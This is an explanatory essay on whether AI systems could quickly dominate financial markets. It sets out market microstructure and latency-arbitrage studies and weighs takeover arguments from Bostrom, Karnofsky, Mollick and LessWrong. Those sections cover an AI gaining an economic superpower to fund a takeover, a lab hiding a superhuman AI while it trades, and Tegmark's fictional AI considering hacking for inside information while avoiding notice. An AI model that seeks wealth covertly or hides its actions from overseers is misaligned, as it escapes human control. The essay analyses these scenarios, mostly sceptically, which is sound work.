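# Could AI Systems Quickly Dominate Financial Markets? The Evidence from High-Frequency Trading and AI Traders

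## What would it mean for an AI to dominate financial markets, and why do some people expect it?

A financial market is a place, now almost always a computer system, where people and firms exchange shares, bonds, currencies and contracts whose value depends on any of these. Programs have sent a large part of the orders for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that algorithmic high-frequency traders accounted for more than half of all equity shares traded on US markets. In high-frequency trading (HFT), programs react within thousandths or millionths of a second and hold what they buy only briefly.

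Some people expect AI to do far more than place a large share of the orders. They think a sufficiently capable system could out-trade everyone else and make itself or its owner enormously rich within months. The idea appears in books on AI risk, fiction, forum arguments and a business professor's social media post. Judging it requires some understanding of where trading profits come from.

### How trading makes money

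For each share, an exchange keeps a list of waiting offers to buy and to sell, the order book. The exchange ranks the offers by price, and offers at the same price by time of arrival. Suppose the book for one company looks like this:

| Waiting offers to buy | Waiting offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 400 shares at $10.00 | 300 shares at $10.02 |
| 600 shares at $9.99 | 500 shares at $10.03 |
| 900 shares at $9.97 | 1,000 shares at $10.05 |

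The spread is the gap between the best price to buy at and the best price to sell at, here two cents. Someone who wants 100 shares immediately pays $10.02 each. Someone who wants 1,000 immediately has to buy all 300 offered at $10.02, all 500 at $10.03 and 200 of those at $10.05, for an average of $10.031. The cheapest offer is then $10.05, three cents higher than before. The buyer's own order has raised the price, an effect traders call price impact. The effect is small here, but it grows with the size of the order, so it matters most to a trader trying to get very big.

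Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker that buys a share at $10.00 and sells it at $10.02 keeps the two cents. But suppose a report makes the share worth $10.10. If another trader buys at $10.02 before the market maker can withdraw its offer, that trader gains eight cents a share and the market maker loses the same amount. The delay between an event and a trader's response reaching the exchange is called latency, and profiting from winning this kind of race is called latency arbitrage. Firms shorten the delay by renting space for their computers beside the exchange's own. Bostrom noted that at this timescale, even the time light takes to travel through a fibre cable becomes significant.

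Traders can make money in four ways. They can provide liquidity, as market makers do, and collect the spread from people who want to trade right now. They can arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If one exchange offers a share at $10.02 while someone on another will pay $10.04, the first trader to act earns the two cents. They can predict prices, for example by working out before others do that a $10 share is really worth $11. And they can bear risk, by holding things that might fall sharply in exchange for a higher average return. Bearing risk doesn't have to take skill. People who simply held the whole US stock market for several decades have generally done much better than people who kept their savings in the bank.

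The return for bearing risk comes from the businesses the investor partly owns, but in the other cases the money comes from other people in the market. Someone who sells an asset worth $11 for $10 loses a dollar, and someone who pays the spread is paying for speed and convenience. So a very good trader's income depends on other people being willing to keep trading at prices that favour that trader.

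### Efficiency, factor exposure and alpha

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so no person or program can expect to profit by acting on it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and another company announces that it will buy them all for $60 each. Traders think there is a 90% chance that the deal goes through, and that the shares will fall back to $50 if it does not. The price will jump to about 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $50 = $59. Someone who reads the announcement five minutes later and buys at $59 has a 90% chance of gaining $1 and a 10% chance of losing $9, for an average profit of zero.

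A trader with a better grasp of competition law might correctly put the chance of the deal at 95%. The share is then worth $59.50 to this trader, so each one bought at $59 brings an expected gain of 50 cents. The trader has found a mistake in the price, but buying pushes the price up, and the mistake is gone once the price reaches $59.50.

Real markets cannot be perfectly efficient, since research costs money and nobody would pay for research that never earned anything. They are efficient relative to the information and tools that traders currently have. AI changes the tools. A trader who alone has a better tool will find pricing mistakes that others have missed, but those mistakes mostly disappear once everyone has it. A speaker in the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session Four* (2026) described the general case, in which financial information becomes cheaper to produce, investors get more precise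 signals about firms' cash flows and future returns, and prices become more informative.

A fund can also get a good result without a good trader. Suppose that in some year cash in the bank earns 4% and the stock market returns 14%, ten points more than cash. A fund that borrows a little and holds 1.2 times its own money in the market earns 4 + 1.2 × 10 = 16%. It has beaten the market by two points, but anybody could have got the same return by borrowing and buying an index fund. All of that return is factor exposure, the part of a return that comes from holding the market or some common style of share, such as recent winners.

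A second fund takes the same exposure and earns 18%. The exposure accounts for 16%, and the remaining 2% is alpha, the usual measure of skill. A fund with positive alpha can still lose money. If the market had fallen by 10% that year, it would have done 14 percentage points worse than cash, which returned 4%. The fund's exposure would then have taken 16.8 points off the cash return, and even with 2 points of alpha the fund would have lost 10.8%.

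One good year also doesn't prove that the alpha was real. If luck alone moves the fund's result by about ten percentage points a year in either direction, it takes roughly a hundred years of records to distinguish an average alpha of 2% from chance, meaning that the alpha is twice as large as its margin of error. Very large edges show up sooner. Skill is also easier to distinguish from luck when a trader makes many small, independent bets instead of a few big ones. This is one reason people can judge an HFT firm's skill within weeks but may disagree about a stock-picker's skill for a whole career.

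### Three kinds of AI trader

The phrase "AI trader" covers programs that have little in common. The simplest is the fast statistical model. An engineer fits a formula, such as a simple regression or a neural network, to past records of the order book. The formula then uses the latest changes in the book to forecast the next few moments. The model can run in millionths of a second and uses only the handful of numbers its designer chose.

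A reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error. Its designers define a reward, such as profit minus trading costs, and let the program try out actions, usually in a simulated market. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the program to favor actions that earned more reward. This suits sequences of decisions in which each one affects the next, such as how to sell a million shares over an afternoon without pushing the price down, or how far a market maker should lower its prices when it already holds more stock than it wants. The difficulty is that the simulation has to respond to the program's orders as real traders would, and nobody has a perfect model of that.

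An LLM trading agent is a program that asks a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, what to buy and sell, and then sends the orders. It can use a court ruling or the tone of an executive's answers to analysts, which a formula based only on the order book cannot. But the model can take several seconds to answer, which is too slow to compete for trades decided within a thousandth of a second.

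These kinds mix in practice. A language model that is far too slow for high-frequency trading may still write the code for a statistical model that is fast enough. The superhuman AI that people imagine taking over the markets is none of the three kinds, but it could presumably build whichever it needed. It would also have to compete with many other AI systems. In 2014, Bostrom described the global financial market as "high-stakes and extremely competitive" for such systems. By then, some trading strategies adapted to changing conditions, some systems correlated prices with keywords in news feeds, and news providers were selling feeds formatted for programs to read.

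### What "dominate" could mean

Dominating a market could mean doing most of the trading, taking most of the trading profit, or owning a large share of wealth. People conflate these very different meanings.

If Bostrom's figure is right, high-frequency traders as a group did most of the trading in US shares more than a decade ago. They did not necessarily take most of the profit, let alone own the companies. A firm that keeps 0.001% of the value of its trades, for example, makes $1 million from $100 billion of trading. A pension fund that buys shares and holds them for thirty years hardly appears in the trading statistics, but it may own far more than the firm whose computers handled its orders.

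Dominance by AI systems as a group is also different from dominance by one system. Thousands of competing programs can together do nearly all the trading while each earns very little. People who expect rapid enrichment expect a single system, or a single owner, to end up with a large share of the world's wealth. The percentage of orders that come from algorithms is therefore weak evidence for their view, though people often cite it.

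### The argument for rapid enrichment

The people who expect this outcome have mostly stated it in a sentence or two, so it is worth writing out what the argument needs:

1. The AI predicts prices, or reacts to events, better than other traders do.
2. It can reinvest its profits at once, and keep earning about the same rate of return on the larger sum.
3. Rivals cannot copy it in time.
4. Nobody stops it.

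If all of this holds, the AI's wealth grows exponentially until it runs out of things to buy.

One commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, suggested that an AI able to integrate many sources of information and anticipate other traders' moves might make 2% a day. Compounded over the roughly 252 trading days in a year, that would multiply its money by about 147. A million dollars would become $147 million after one year, $21.6 billion after two, $3.2 trillion after three and $467 trillion after four. The last figure is roughly equal to all the household wealth in the world. An AI company that started with a billion dollars would reach these amounts about 1.4 years sooner.

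This argument depends almost entirely on reinvestment. Suppose the same trader still makes 2% a day, but the strategy only works on the first million dollars, so each day's profit has to sit in a bank account. After a year the trader has made about $5 million, which is a superb return but too small to threaten anyone else in the market. Whether an AI could become rich enough to dominate markets therefore depends very little on forecasting skill alone.

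The sense in which AI could "dominate" also depends on which premises hold. If an AI trades better than its rivals but can't reinvest its profits, it might earn a large share of all trading profit and still own a tiny share of the world's wealth. If rivals can copy it quickly, AI systems may do almost all the trading while competition leaves little profit for any one of them.

Bostrom's version is the most general. Chapter 6 of the book, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI to take control of the world. One is economic productivity, which would make money to spend on the takeover. The others include hacking, social manipulation and improving the AI's own intelligence. To have a superpower, an AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation in that area. An AI with the economic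 superpower therefore satisfies the first premise more or less by definition, and presumably the third as well. The claim that any AI would have it rests on Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so on. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, describes the economic superpower as an ability to "quickly generate vast wealth" for the AI or its human allies. Neither Bostrom's list nor Karnofsky's paraphrase singles out the stock market as the place to do it.

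Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". He argued that the first laboratory to build one would therefore "almost certainly keep it quiet" for as long as it could, since trading "beats charging for API access" (charging other companies to use the model). The news site gentic.news quoted his post in *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026).

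Mollick's post is short, and one should not read too much into it. But it adds a reason, missing from Bostrom's list, why the third and fourth premises might hold for a while. Rivals cannot copy a system they have never heard of, and a regulator will not look for it. However, the argument relies heavily on the words "by definition". A superhuman AI is by definition better than a human, but in a market it has to beat the price, which already combines the judgement of thousands of people and their machines.

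A commenter under *Superintelligence 8* thought that even a narrow AI, able only to buy and sell equities, could do great damage if it traded well enough to gain a very large percentage of the world's assets. It could work inside an ordinary hedge fund, and by the time anyone worried, it might be too late to stop it. The money would give its owners power, including the power to pay for research into more general AI. The commenter conceded that this scenario depends on one AI being much better than its competitors.

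Another participant disagreed, arguing that the world "would shut down the stockmarkets permanently" long before one trader owned everything. After that, the commenter said, anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them on paper, in person, and prove that they were not a robot. This is an objection to the fourth premise, and a fair one, because a fortune in shares consists of entries in a register and lasts only as long as other people honour the register. A third commenter saw nothing special about finance and would have worried more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because such an AI would know how to deal with the physical world.

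Fiction gives more detail than the arguments do. In a passage from *Life 3.0* that also appeared in the magazine Nautilus, the physicist Max Tegmark tells of the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company whose AI, Prometheus, redesigns itself over a weekend. Prometheus starts by doing small online chores on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, and at first the team's money doubles every eight hours. Then the supply of chores begins to run short, and the team finds that it cannot make more than about a million dollars a day without attracting attention.

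In Tegmark's story, the team next considers making a fortune on the stock market. New rules on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, have narrowed its options there. The team also calculates that Prometheus would beat other investors but earn far less than it could by making its own products. It drops a plan to hack companies for inside information and bet on shares that are about to jump, because people might notice. It sells animated films instead, and within three months it takes in more than $100 million a day. Tegmark assumes a superhuman AI, fast reinvestment and successful secrecy, and the team still finds trading less attractive than selling products.

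### The LessWrong exchange and the sceptics' opening reply

*Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World*, a short story on LessWrong, makes the same choice for a different reason. Brian asks his AI, Pinky, how soon they can take over the world and whether they should play the stock market to pay for it. Pinky replies that the market will play a role, "but it's not that inefficient", and that they don't have much money to start with. It proposes to replace call centres, the media, advertising and the whole software industry, which will bring in a few trillion dollars over a few years, but taking over the world needs at least fifteen trillion. The author does not believe in this scenario, and assumes that thinking is not the main bottleneck in the economy only to explore what the other bottlenecks might be.

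A commenter on this story proposed the 2% a day, and the exchange that followed contains most of the arguments on both sides. The author agreed that an AI could probably earn that return with a small account, but said it gets much harder at scale. Another commenter explained why with the example of a drug company whose shares trade at $10. The AI has worked out that they will be worth $20 once the results of a clinical trial come out. Only so many shares are for sale between $10 and $20. The AI can buy them all, but doing so drives the price up to $20, where it can no longer profit by buying more.

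In a made-up example, owners will sell 100,000 more shares for each dollar that the price rises. The AI can then buy a million shares at an average of $15, for $15 million, and gain $5 million. An AI with $15 billion would gain the same $5 million, and so would an AI a hundred times as clever, because the first AI already knew the answer.

The optimist in the exchange had a good response, which was to find another drug company. An AI can double its capacity by running more copies of itself, and two hedge funds of ten people each do find about twice as many opportunities as one. It could go on like this until the whole market was as efficient as the AI could make it, and by then the AI would probably account for a large part or even most of the trading. As for competition, other traders would have little ability to imitate its methods, so its edge would last until they gave up and left. The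 optimist also questioned whether market efficiency was even relevant. It means that traders have used up the opportunities that *current* tools can find, and an AI with access to a technology company's data might work out who was taking part in a clinical trial and how they were doing. (The legality of this did not come up.)

Someone else argued that a trader who could predict the market well enough over short periods would make money until everyone else became afraid to trade, and could then charge a wide spread on whatever trades people still had to make. In this scenario, an AI dominates the market but ruins it in the process, and how much it earns depends on when the other traders leave.

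Sceptics reply first that returns to intelligence diminish. One sceptic in the exchange, who thought a technological singularity possible, argued that doubling intelligence does not double results, and that most price movements are either random or follow patterns that no algorithm can find. Even a machine a million times more intelligent than a genius would call a fair coin correctly only half the time. How much of the movement in prices is similarly unpredictable is an empirical question. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* quoted in [8], objected more broadly to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. A superintelligence might stand to us as a human stands to a mouse, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?", since an elephant has a much bigger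 brain than a mouse but does not control what the mouse does.

Making an AI trader cleverer could bring diminishing returns while running more copies of it brings steady returns, provided that the copies find different pricing mistakes. But a thousand copies of one model, trained on the same data, may all find the same mistake and bid against each other for the same shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the general problem of an AI that invests in its own intelligence, including how much that investment returns, whether the AI can reinvest the return in more thinking, and whether the process then dies out or grows explosively. For an AI trader, this process also depends on money. Better thinking has to yield profit, the profit has to buy more thinking or larger positions, and those have to yield profit again at a similar rate.

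The other part of the reply is that competitors copy a firm's advantage. A trading firm can keep its code secret, but its trades move prices that others are watching, and its employees leave for competitors. If its advantage comes from a better AI model, it lasts only until another laboratory builds one as good. The economist Robin Hanson considered an extreme case in *Fund UberTool?*, which imagines a business plan pitched to a venture capitalist. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements to itself, and put all its resources into making its toolmakers more productive. Mollick's secretive laboratory is much like UberTool, except that it also trades in financial markets. Hanson objects that such bursts of mutual improvement are fairly common and usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than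 three in human history have been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

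## How much money does being faster earn?

Machines overtook people in high-frequency trading long ago, so its profits can help us judge whether an AI could make the fortune some people expect. Fast firms earn money in several ways, and economists have measured one of them, latency arbitrage, with unusual care.

### One race, step by step

A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fixes a price today for a deal at a later date. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) on the same index is a share in a basket of those companies. The future trades in Chicago, and the fund trades on stock exchanges around New York. Both follow the same index, so when one price moves, the other must too.

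Suppose the best offer to buy the fund is $500.00 and the best offer to sell is $500.02, where a single market maker is offering 1,000 shares. The futures price jumps, and anyone watching both markets can work out that the fund is now worth $500.10. Five equally informed firms see the jump at the same instant. One of them is the market maker, which sends a message to cancel its offer. Each of the other four sends an order to buy all 1,000 shares at $500.02, or nothing if the shares have gone. The messages reach the exchange a few microseconds (millionths of a second) apart:

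| Microseconds after the first message | Sender | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firm A | Buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Buys all 1,000 |
| 7 | Firm B | Buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Fails, no shares left |
| 11 | Market maker | Cancel the offer | Fails, too late |
| 14 | Firm C | Buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Fails |
| 22 | Firm D | Buy 1,000 at $500.02 | Fails |

Firm A has gained 8 cents on each of 1,000 shares, or $80, which the market maker has lost. Firm A had no information that the others lacked, but it was seven microseconds faster than Firm B, which made nothing.

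### Why there is a prize when everyone has the news

This is odd, because in an efficient market nobody should be able to profit from news that everyone already has. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) traces the problem to exchanges treating time as continuous and processing messages one at a time. If five firms respond to the same news, the exchange has to process one firm's message first, even if all five have identical machines, and that firm takes all the profit. Slides from a later NBER talk on this work describe the profit as a violation of market efficiency "built directly into the market design".

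In the model, the other firms' winnings come from the market maker. If the fund's price jumps like this ten times an hour, in either direction, the prizes come to $800 an hour. Each of the five firms is equally likely to be first, so the market maker cancels in time after one jump in five and loses an average of $640 an hour on the rest. Each of the other four firms wins one race in five and earns an average of $160 an hour.

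The market maker could stop making offers and join the snipers, so it will only carry on if it also ends up with $160 an hour. To do that, it has to collect $800 an hour from ordinary investors through the spread. At one cent a share (half of the two-cent spread), investors would have to trade 80,000 shares an hour. If they trade only 40,000, the market maker has to widen the spread to 3.6 cents, which brings in $720 an hour. The jumps are then also worth $720 an hour, because the wider spread gives snipers a slightly worse price. In both cases, investors pay the full value of the jumps, and the five firms divide it equally.

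In general, with N fast firms, each expects 1/N of the prize. The spread settles where

I × s/2 = (P + Q) × L

Here s is the spread and I is the rate at which investors trade. P is the rate at which public news moves the price, Q is the rate at which somebody trades on private information, and L is the market maker's average loss when either happens. The term with P is the cost of latency arbitrage. The term with Q is the cost of trading with people who know more than the market maker, a problem much older than latency arbitrage.

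Speed itself does not appear in the formula. If all five firms pay to halve their reaction times, the prize stays the same and each still expects a fifth of it. Equipment costs also limit how many firms can take part. If fast machines and data links cost each firm $100 an hour, prizes of $800 an hour can support at most eight firms, and with eight, all the prize money goes on equipment. An AI that joined five firms and was just as fast as them would expect a sixth of the prize. To get all of it, the AI would have to be first every time, and whether anyone can keep such a lead is a separate question.

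Cramton and colleagues estimated that all firms together could earn about $75 million a year by being faster to trade on price gaps between the S&P 500 future and the matching fund. Firms also race to trade on gaps between Treasury bonds of slightly different maturities, between an option and its underlying share, and between prices for the same share on the 16 US stock exchanges. Researchers could not get a total by adding up such pairs, because they could only include the ones they had thought of.

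### The messages that failed

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, got around this by using the exchange's own message records. Most research on trading uses the public record of the order book, which shows Firm A's purchase but not the four messages that failed, because a failed message changes nothing in the book. The race therefore looks like a single trade by one firm. The exchange has a record of the failed messages because it has to tell each losing firm that it was too late.

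The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain these records from the London Stock Exchange. The records covered the large and medium-sized companies in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted data, the researchers had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock recorded when each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network, where the sender could no longer speed it up.

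Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to reach the exchange so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to answer a message, and the quickest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. The window for a race was therefore about 200 microseconds on average, and never more than 500.

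By this count, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random times, only one or two apparent races a day would have occurred within 200 microseconds. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's and won only because the exchange's computers happened to pass it along faster.

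All of a share's races together took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but they accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. The average race was worth about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move), or roughly £2, and even a race at the 90th percentile was worth only about £7. A second after the race, about 20% of winners were losing money on the trade. Racing was still far safer than ordinary high-frequency trading. Aquilina and colleagues cite the chief executive of Virtu, a large trading firm, who indicated that only 51 or 52% of its trades made money.

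The top three firms won about 55% of the races and the top six won 82%. The top three also had 66% of the losses, and the top six had 87%, so firms outside the top six hardly competed. The most successful firm won 21% of FTSE 100 races and came first among the losers in another 18%. This looks like the model's group of N equally fast firms, with N around six, though their chances of winning were somewhat uneven.

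Those slower firms, however, supplied much of the money. The top six did about 80% of the buying and selling against out-of-date offers, while firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers that were hit. Four of the six were mainly snipers and took about five times as much in races as they offered. The other two mixed sniping with market making. Being fast gave market makers little protection, as the top six lost 1.70 basis points on the offers that others hit in races and everyone else lost 1.93.

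### From £2 to $5 billion

The total follows from a short chain of multiplications:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Races a day, all FTSE 350 shares | 71,493 |
| × average prize of £1.85 | about £132,000 a day |
| ÷ about £3.2 billion of daily trading | 0.42 basis points |
| × about $114 trillion of share trading worldwide in 2018 | about $4.8 billion a year |

Aquilina and colleagues call the 0.42 basis points, or £42 per million pounds traded, a latency arbitrage tax. As a share of trading outside the races only, the tax is 0.53 basis points. Investors outside the races were paying market makers a little over three basis points a trade, so removing the races would cut that cost by about 17%.

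The last multiplication requires by far the biggest assumption, that races cost the same fraction of trading everywhere as they did in London during nine weeks of 2015. The three big US exchange groups account for 58% of the $4.8 billion, but the study contains no US messages. The true US figure may well be higher, since US shares trade on many more venues than British ones, which creates more out-of-date prices to trade against. Another 13% comes from Shanghai and Shenzhen, where the estimate may be too high because investors generally cannot resell a share on the day they buy it. The worldwide trading figures also leave out private venues, which have races too, and include some opening and closing auctions, which don't.

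The definition of a race matters even more. The worldwide total falls to $2.3 billion with a window of 50 microseconds and rises to $8.4 billion with one of 3 milliseconds. The longer window catches races between moderately fast firms, but it may also catch firms that were reacting to one another. As a partly independent check, Aquilina and colleagues applied their 17% to Virtu's figures for spreads around the world and got about $6 billion.

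Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, an industry blog post, raises three objections to the study. The first is that the sample is small for a worldwide conclusion, which is fair. The second is that the study leaves out trading fees, but these were small. London charged its biggest customers 0.15 basis points for this kind of order, and the average race earned 1.66 basis points. The third is that the firm that makes an offer and the firm that takes it may be the same, in which case nobody has gained anything. The study's figures limit how much this can matter. The study sorts firms into the four snipers, the two mixed firms and everyone else, and a firm that trades with itself must be in the same group on both sides. Trades within a group made up only 22% of the volume in races, and most of them were presumably between different firms.

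So the total for shares in 2018 was probably around $5 billion, give or take a factor of two. The total grows with trading volume and volatility, and the same method gives $6.5 to $7 billion for 2020, the first year of the pandemic. These figures are before the costs of cables, computers and engineers.

This is a lot of money for six firms, but very little compared with the fortunes in the argument for rapid enrichment. A firm that won 21% of the money available from latency arbitrage worldwide would take in about $1 billion a year. An AI that won every race would take in $4.8 billion a year, or about $19 million per trading day. The imagined trader who starts with $1 million and makes 2% a day would have more than $950 million in less than a year and a half, and would then need to make more than $19 million a day to keep up that rate. Any further capital would earn nothing from latency arbitrage,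 because the amount available depends on how much other people trade and how often prices jump.

### Newer measurements

Firms have become faster since the London data were collected in 2015. Digital AI Finance's *Chapter 8*, an online text that draws on a March 2025 document about the German futures exchange Eurex, gives the fastest reaction there as 2.8 microseconds, compared with a minimum of 29 in London. The two exchanges measure slightly different things, but not different enough to explain a tenfold improvement. By 2025 the trading firm Mosaic was in a public dispute with Eurex over "corrupted" messages, which Eurex denied were swamping its systems. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates* (2025) describes the race there as decided by a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

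Reacting faster does not necessarily earn more money, and public data does not show how much speed earns. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed more than a year of trading in Nasdaq index futures at the Chicago exchange CME. The exchange often processed transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other, as it would if traders were racing. But Maciejewski does not settle why the orders arrived so close together, and the public feed does not contain enough information to tell. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports the same limit in its own data, which includes only the winners of races and so understates the competition.

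A third approach is to count opportunities. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) records one whenever the midpoint between the best prices jumps more than a cent above the previous offer to sell, or more than a cent below the previous offer to buy. This measures how often somebody could have made money, but not who tried or what they earned. The old London figure is still the one to use for the total prize.

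A trading strategy can also succeed almost every time and earn very little. Dark pools are private venues that do not display their waiting orders, and many copy their prices from a public exchange, so those prices can be slightly out of date. In the United States in 2015 and 2016, the combined public price feed arrived about 1,128 microseconds after the event, while the direct feeds that some firms paid for took only tens of microseconds. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of dark-pool trades at out-of-date prices. But an earlier estimate for UK dark pools, cited by Aquilina and colleagues, put the potential profit at about £4.2 million a year.

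### Is it a myth?

Most people can ignore latency arbitrage. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence because of it. A pension fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000, which is worth complaining about but too little to make much difference to anyone's retirement. The writer Michael Lewis said in 2014 that the market was "rigged". Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth", which is hard to defend given that there is a race every minute in every large British share. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both views.

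### Batch auctions and speed bumps

If the profit from being faster comes from the exchange's rules, an exchange could eliminate it by changing them. Cramton and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price.

When the fund jumps from about $500 to $500.10, the market maker now usually has enough time to withdraw its offer, some hundredths of a second. If it doesn't, the four other firms all have orders in the same auction, where being first no longer helps. They have to outbid one another, which pushes the price to about $500.10, so the market maker sells its shares for what they are worth. A lead of ten microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval, or about one time in 10,000.

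This removes P from the formula for the spread but leaves Q, so market makers still lose to people with private information. It is less clear whether batch auctions are still the better design once those losses are included. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) modeled both kinds of loss in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*. They confirmed that batch auctions are better when nobody has private information, and found that the effect of each kind of loss depends on the details of the market's design.

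Speed bumps are a milder remedy, in which the exchange briefly delays incoming orders so that market makers can correct their prices. If the delay applies equally to the market maker's cancellation and the snipers' orders, they still arrive in the same sequence. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which mainly protects a special kind of order whose price IEX itself updates without the delay. The Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2019 proposed to delay only the orders that take an existing offer, which would have targeted sniping directly. Chicago's plan never took effect, and US regulators rejected EDGA's in 2020.

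Evidence from real batch auctions is hard to interpret. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. The pandemic was changing spreads worldwide that month, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of the auctions' effect.

Exchanges also have a reason not to try to end the speed race. *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, explains that modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would lose some of its best customers for these products. The winners of the $5 billion buy them too, so they pay part of that money to the exchanges.

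The cryptocurrency Ethereum processes trades in blocks, one every 12 seconds, but still executes the trades within each block one by one. Between blocks, prices stand still on its decentralised exchanges, which are programs that run on the blockchain, while prices on ordinary crypto exchanges such as Binance keep moving. This often creates a price gap by the next block, and whoever trades first in that block gets to exploit it. Traders compete for this position partly by paying the block's builder, the firm that chooses and orders the trades.

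Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, identified 7.2 million of these trades between August 2023 and March 2025. They put the total revenue at $233.8 million, or about $32 a trade, though they estimated the Binance side because it is not public. Nineteen firms shared this revenue, with three taking about three quarters of it. An earlier count, cited in *Second Thoughts* (2026), found that one trader made 55.7% of such trades in the summer of 2023.

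Slower trading did not eliminate the profits or spread them more widely, but it did change who kept them. Firms that sent their trades to many builders kept more of their revenue than firms tied exclusively to one builder, which passed most of theirs on to it. Wu and colleagues found that some of these exclusive firms at times paid out more than they earned.

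## Does the fastest firm take most of the profit, and can newcomers catch up?

Six firms won 82% of the races in London, but we can't learn from nine weeks of messages whether the same firms keep winning for years, or how much of a firm's total income depends on its speed. That requires several years of trading records that name the traders. Sweden's financial regulator has them because financial firms in the European Union must report their share trades to a regulator, whichever exchange or dark pool they use.

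Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, used this record to follow trading in the shares of 25 large Swedish companies from January 2010 to December 2014. They found 25 trading firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders, and studied the 16 that traded substantial amounts. They calculated a firm's daily revenue as the cash it received from selling shares, minus the cash it spent buying them, plus the closing value of whatever it still held. This measure doesn't subtract exchange fees, technology costs or pay.

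### How to time a trading firm

Outsiders cannot see when a trading firm's computers receive new information, so the researchers needed an event that the firm could not control and would want to react to. They chose the moment somebody accepts one of the firm's waiting offers. Suppose a firm is offering 500 Volvo shares and another trader buys them. If the firm then takes someone else's offer in Volvo on the same exchange 60 microseconds later, it needed at most 60 microseconds to learn of the sale, decide what to do and get an order back to the exchange.

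For each firm in each month, Baron and colleagues collected every such gap shorter than a second and picked the one with only a thousandth of the gaps below it. With 10,000 gaps in a month, that is roughly the tenth shortest. This approximates the firm's best reaction time without relying on a single outlier. The second trade may not always be a reaction to the first. The method also can't time firms that only post offers or only take them, but those firms did almost none of the trading.

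The firms' reaction times ranged from tens of microseconds for the fastest to around half a second for the slowest few, with a median of about 22 milliseconds. Many were evidently not trying to be first. From 2010 to 2014, the leader's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10, while the average across all the firms stayed near 25 milliseconds.

### Rank matters more than microseconds

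A firm's revenue appears to depend more on its speed rank than on its reaction time itself. When Baron and colleagues compared revenue with reaction time alone, slower firms earned clearly less. But once they added each firm's rank in that month, the effect of reaction time almost disappeared. This makes sense because a reaction time of 62 microseconds was the best in the market in 2010 but six times slower than the leader's in 2014.

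Rank predicted a lot. After adjusting for how much stock a firm carried, how long it held it and how often it took other traders' offers, firms outside the top five earned about 10,900 kronor a day. Firms in the top five earned about 15,500 more, and the fastest firm another 24,600 on top of that. The fastest therefore made about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. Without the adjustments, the gaps are wider:

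| Speed rank in that month | Estimated revenue per day (kronor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65,000 |
| 2 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 42,000 |
| 4 | 31,000 |
| 5 | 19,000 |
| Each slower firm | 7,000 |

About 12 of the firms were active in an average month. By these estimates, the fastest took about a quarter of all the revenue, and the top five took nearly four fifths. So the fastest firm takes more of the profit than any other firm, but not most of it. London was similar, with the most successful firm winning 21% of the races.

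The premium for ranking first depends on the measure of speed. When Baron and colleagues ranked firms by how often they were first to post an offer at a newly empty price, the premium was about twice as large. When they ranked firms by average reaction time, counting only reactions within a millisecond, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Under all three measures, high-ranking firms earned more than low-ranking ones.

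### More trades, not better ones

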